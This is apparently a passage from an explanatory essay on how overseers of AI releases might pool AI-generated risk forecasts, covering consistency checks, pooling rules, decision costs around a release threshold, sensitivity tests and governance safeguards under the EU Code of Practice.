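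The models that Paleka and colleagues tested often failed consistency checks. On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks comparing its forecasts for an event and its opposite, and 56% of those comparing its forecasts for paraphrased questions. The models date from 2024 and current ones are probably more consistent, but an operator would do better to run the checks than to assume so.

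Some of the checks also helped predict accuracy. Across forecasters, inconsistency on conditional probabilities correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score on platform questions and at 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. The check on an event and its opposite was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Few forecasters were tested, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so consistency may not cause the accuracy.

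An experiment in the same study supports that doubt. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove particular kinds of contradictions. The adjusted forecasts did better on checks for those contradictions, but not reliably on other checks, and they weren't reliably more accurate. A forecaster that always says 50% passes several of the checks without knowing anything, so training a model to pass them could make its forecasts consistent but uninformative.

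Consistency can't show that the overall level of risk is right, and that level is what the overseer most needs to know about a system with no precedent. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 0.6% after a pass and 10% after a failure, with the same 76% chance of passing, and the overall risk at 2.9%. These forecasts are as consistent as those that gave 9%, but they lead to the opposite decision on releasing without a test.

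Pooled probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other even when each forecaster's are consistent. Suppose one forecaster gives a system a 90% chance of passing the test and a 1% risk of an incident if it does. Another gives it a 10% chance of passing and a 21% risk if it does. The probabilities that the system both passes and causes an incident are then 0.9% and 2.1%. Averaging each answer separately gives a 50% chance of passing, an 11% risk after a pass, and a 1.5% chance of both. These averages are inconsistent because a 50% chance of passing and a 1.5% chance of both imply a 3% risk after a pass.

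If the two forecasters deserve equal trust before the test, 3% is the better figure. A pass is nine times as likely under the first forecaster's view as under the second's, so the first deserves nine times the weight once the system has passed. An overseer who averages the conditional forecasts directly gets 11% and delays the release, while one who averages the other two answers and then divides gets 3% and releases the system.

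## Using a pooled forecast in an oversight decision

There are few published examples of anyone using AI forecasts to oversee AI. Most of the published work on this is research or proposals, although companies and governments may use such forecasts without saying so.

### Who uses AI forecasts

The clearest public example is about American democracy. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows AI forecasts from three companies (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) beside the median forecasts of surveyed experts and the probabilities on Metaculus. It also includes each AI system's reasoning.

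Risk researchers use AI systems as stand-ins for expert panels. In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons, and revise. A human panel typically takes three to four months. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) pairs a human Delphi panel with a simulated one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was prompted to answer as various cybersecurity experts. The experiment used AI because the risk models required thousands of estimates of how much AI would help attackers. One human expert then looked for implausible values, which could catch an absurd number but would probably miss a 4% that should have been 8%.

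In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels against the known success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one result and asked five simulated experts to estimate it from the others. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points for the two frontier models, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other agents. But the panelists' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent outperformed every agent the panel had seen, and an overseer judging a new frontier system is in much the same position as that panel.

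Success rates vary far more than incident risks do, so these errors can't be directly converted into errors around a 6% threshold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that benchmarks such as ForecastBench have not yet targeted the technical questions most relevant to AI risk.

European rules allow pooled forecasts but do not require them. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. Under its safety rules, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. They may consider "aggregate forecasts" when making these estimates. Developers must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a label such as "moderate" is enough. They normally define the risk tiers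 that govern a release by what the model can do, so a developer could comply without producing a numerical probability.

Human forecasters provide some precedents. Astral Codex Ten recalls that Google DeepMind once used superforecasters to predict risks from one of its models. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026 draws on research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD for its scenarios and forecasts, though it makes no specific policy recommendations. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes a competition in which the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting supplied forecasts on five AI scenarios for entrants to turn into advice for officials. The organisers imagined an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation, and someone with so little time will probably remember one number from the brief.

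Other uses are still proposals. Mantic aims to supply forecasts to businesses and governments, according to UKTN's *AI startup that 'predicts' world events emerges from stealth with £3m* (2025). Alexander suggests that people in AI safety could quickly bring AI forecasters into policy and grantmaking if the systems could forecast AI progress.

His own experience shows how hard that may be. In the earlier Astral Codex Ten post, he asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system put the chance at 1%, and Preseen's put it at 2.2%. His movement was spending heavily on this goal, and he set the forecasts aside because he thought the question was outside the range these systems are good at, which he admitted was "a bad look". The forecasts wouldn't have been enough to decide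 whether to fund the work anyway, since a funder also needs to know how much the money raises the chance of a treaty, and a project with a 1% chance can be worth funding if success matters enough.

### What a wrong decision costs

In the running example, releasing a system with risk p causes an average loss of 100p, and delaying it causes a loss of 6. A wrong decision increases the average loss by the difference between the two. If the true risk is 4.8%, delaying by mistake causes a loss of 6 instead of 4.8, an increase of 1.2. If the true risk is 10%, releasing by mistake causes an average loss of 10 instead of 6, an increase of 4.

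An error in the forecast matters only if it changes the decision. If an error of 3 percentage points turns 20% into 17%, the overseer would delay either way, but if it turns 4.8% into 7.8%, the overseer would delay instead of releasing. The table assumes that the pool's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| True risk | Better decision | Loss from the wrong decision | Chance of the wrong decision | Average loss |
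|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 5 | 16% | 0.8 |
| 4.8% | Release | 1.2 | 41% | 0.5 |
| 10% | Delay | 4 | 21% | 0.8 |
| 20% | Delay | 14 | 0.3% | 0.04 |

The overseer makes the most mistakes when the true risk is near the threshold, but those mistakes do little harm. Under these assumptions, the average loss never exceeds about 0.85, a seventh of the loss from a delay, whatever the true risk. So a rather inaccurate pool can still be good enough for this decision.

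The pooled forecast wouldn't be accurate enough for more severe harms. With an incident cost of 6,000 and a threshold of 0.1%, the overseer could lose up to 51 per release on average from the same random errors. A consistent bias is also worse than random error. If the pool gives 4.8% to every system and the true risk is always 10%, the overseer releases all of them and loses 400 over a hundred releases.

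An overseer who can't tell whether the risk is 4.8% or 10% should lean towards delay, because releasing by mistake is more than three times as bad as delaying by mistake. Delay is the better choice if there is more than a 23% chance that the higher figure is right.

### A sensitivity test

The overseer can check how much the decision depends on how the pool was built by recomputing the pooled forecast with several pooling rules, leaving out each family of models in turn, and rerunning the forecasters without any market price in their prompts. This test is an inference from the evidence on pooling rules, shared errors and copied prices, not an established procedure.

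Suppose models A and B each produced 45 of the 2% forecasts, and model C produced the ten 30% forecasts. Suppose also that the prompts for A and B included a market price of 2 cents, and that their forecasts rise to 5% without it.

| Version of the pool | Median | Log-odds pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hundred forecasts | 2.0% | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Without model A, or without model B | 2.0% | 3.4% | 7.1% |
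| Without model C | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| No market price in the prompts | 5.0% | 6.1% | 7.5% |

If the original hundred traded instead, the price could be anywhere from 2.7 to 10 cents, depending on how they bet. The results fall on both sides of 6%, so the pool doesn't settle the decision, though an overseer who saw only the first row would have thought it did.

The table shows that the result depends heavily on whether model C's forecast is based on a real finding, so somebody should read its reasoning. They should also check whether the 2% forecasts from A and B were each based on separate reasoning, since the result depends on that too.

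The overseer can also withhold one piece of evidence at a time to see how much the forecast depends on it, as Lorenz and Fritz did. When they hid the names of the AI agents and the benchmark, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates on the benchmark Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22, because the panel had relied mostly on knowing which agents it was judging. If the pooled forecast fell from 8% to 4% whenever the prompt included one particular safety report, the decision would depend on that report, and the overseer would learn more from checking it than from collecting another hundred forecasts.

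The overseer should choose the versions before seeing any results. With enough versions, almost any pooled forecast near the threshold will cross it in at least one, and a developer could keep adding versions until one favoured release. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the forecast is accurate, because all the versions would agree if every forecaster had read the same false page.

### Ranking risks, triggering tests and blocking releases

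An overseer with a hundred possible risks and enough staff to examine ten can use forecasts to choose where to start. If the pool doubles every probability, the order stays the same. But an overseer will usually want to rank risks by expected harm, and then the sizes of the probabilities matter too. A data leak with a 10% chance and a loss of 10 has an expected harm of 1. A cyberattack with a 1% chance and a loss of 200 has an expected harm of 2, so it comes first. If the true chance of the cyberattack is 0.1% and the forecaster can't go below 1%, its expected harm is really 0.2 and it should have come second. The mistake takes up some staff time and delays work on the data leak.

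A forecast can also trigger a further test. Suppose a test costs 1, catches 80% of the systems that would cause an incident, and passes all the others. The overseer delays any system that fails. The average cost of testing a system with risk p is

1 + 0.8p × 6 + 0.2p × 100 = 1 + 24.8p.

Testing first is better than releasing immediately if p is above 1.3%, and better than delaying immediately if p is below 20%. The overseer's pooling rules gave results from 2% to 10%, so testing is the best choice whichever rule is used. The overseer can therefore use the forecast to decide whether to test first, even though it wasn't accurate enough to settle the release decision. If the test also failed some safe systems, testing would be the best choice over a narrower range of p.

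| Use | What the number must get right | Result for the hundred forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which risks to examine first | The order of the risks | Ahead of risks below 2%, behind equally harmful risks above 10% |
| Triggering a further test | Whether the risk is between 1.3% and 20% | Test, under every pooling rule |
| Approving or blocking a release | Which side of 6% the risk is on | Depends on the pooling rule |

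After a release, an overseer could rerun the pooled forecast every day and investigate if it rises. This warning system needs stable forecasts more than exact ones. If the daily result varies randomly around 3% with a standard deviation of 1 point, an alarm threshold of 5% will produce about eight false alarms a year, and a threshold of 6% about one every two years. Data on how people use a model may give better warning. At a July 2026 meeting with developers, the EU's AI Office explained how such data can support monitoring after release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

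### Whether to act on an imperfect forecast

The main argument for acting on imperfect forecasts is that the alternative is often unaided judgment, which people rarely score for accuracy. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic predictions, in which specialists were barely more accurate than chance. Nobody knew this until Tetlock recorded the predictions and compared them with what happened. A safety board that releases a system because its members "feel comfortable" leaves no record that anyone could use to check their judgment.

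In the 2022 tournament, domain experts underestimated AI progress by less than the superforecasters did. Tetlock's result doesn't show that AI safety experts are equally poor forecasters in their own field, so a board shouldn't simply replace its experts with a pool. It could ask both for probabilities and track how accurate each one is.

One objection is that a pooled figure such as 4.8% looks like a precise measurement, even when other reasonable ways of combining the same forecasts give anything from 2% to 10%. AI may make this worse. Astral Codex Ten observes that people often dismiss a human forecast of 11% as too precise to be believable, and predicts that they will accept the same figure from an AI system because they already imagine that machines think in such precise figures. Reporting the range from the sensitivity test would help, though an official with 15 minutes may still want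 a single number.

Relying on a pooled forecast can also blur responsibility. If a release goes wrong, the board can blame the forecast, the forecasting company can reply that 4.8% did not rule out failure, and nobody answers for the decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers who follow the Code must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. A pool could do some of the support and monitoring, but ownership has to stay with a person who can explain the decision and lose their job over it. The Code also requires developers to justify each release in detail and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, requirements that a pooled probability alone would hardly satisfy.

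Forecasters may also face pressure. A company that sells forecasts to AI developers has a reason not to alarm them. Even honest forecasts can mislead if the developer chooses among them. Suppose ten companies estimate a true risk of 8%, with independent errors of about 2 points. The lowest of the ten estimates will average 4.9%, so a developer that submits only that estimate will usually get approval for its release. Harford also worries that the world's most powerful companies control these systems, since predictions are often attempts to shape the future.

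A developer can also argue for a higher threshold. Some developers' safety frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses for cases where a competitor deploys a potentially unsafe system. CADE reports that the AI Office wants developers to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. If an overseer accepted that a rival's launch had raised the loss from a delay from 6 to 9, the threshold would rise to 9%, and a forecast of 8% would no longer block the release.

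Harford also objects that forecasting is often valuable for the thinking it requires, which people skip when they get the answer from a machine, and he compares this to having a language model write an essay. This seems right for a safety board, whose members need to understand how a system could fail in order to respond when it does. The board could keep much of this benefit by having each member write down a probability and the reasons for it before seeing the pooled forecast. That takes perhaps an hour and creates a record, which unaided judgment usually lacks.

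### Safeguards and their costs

An overseer could start with a trial period in which the pool makes forecasts but nobody acts on them. This would expose practical problems such as ambiguous questions and answers that change from run to run. It would reveal little about how accurately the pool forecasts incidents, because a year of monthly releases may well produce none. Adding questions that resolve sooner, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within 30 days, would build a track record faster. The trial also can't show how forecasters will behave once a release depends on their forecasts. And if the pool is better than the board's own judgment, the board will make worse decisions than necessary during the trial.

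Publishing each forecast lets outsiders repeat the sensitivity test. Bright Line Watch publishes individual forecasts with their reasoning, and keeps questions on the page after they resolve or Metaculus annuls them, so bad forecasts stay visible. However, Mantic's system made its forecasts on 16 June, while some of FutureSearch's are from late July, so some of the disagreement may come from six weeks of news. An overseer should set one deadline for all forecasts and publish them only after it, because forecasters who can see earlier answers may copy them. If the reasoning draws on confidential test results, the overseer would have to remove those passages, and outsiders would then be unable to check the most important evidence.

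Using forecasters from several developers reduces the influence of any one company's model, and the overseer can leave out the model of the company whose release is under review. But the overseer then has to give the other forecasters the evidence, and few developers will want their test logs shared with systems that run on a competitor's computers. The overseer could instead run open-weight models on its own machines, though these may be less capable forecasters.

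An independent party should write the questions, since a developer could get a low forecast by choosing the wording. Suppose the true risk of a serious incident is 10%, but the question counts only incidents that the developer discloses, and it discloses 60% of them. The correct forecast is then 6%, and an overseer who doesn't notice the wording will think the risk is at the threshold when it is well above it. Even careful question writers make mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz found that human and AI estimates of a ransomware risk differed systematically because the question was unclear about what to take as given, and the estimates agreed once the wording was clear. An independent writer needs time, technical knowledge and access to the system before release. If the developer pays for all this and can choose a different writer next time, the writer is under the same pressure as the forecasters.

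Finally, the overseer can build in a safety margin. The Code requires one when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must account for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". With a margin of 2 points, the overseer would release only systems with a pooled forecast below 4%, so a system at 4.8% would wait. If the forecasts are right, each unnecessary delay costs up to 2. The margin is justified if the pooled forecast is more likely to be too low than too high. An overseer could reasonably suspect this of forecasters that have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.
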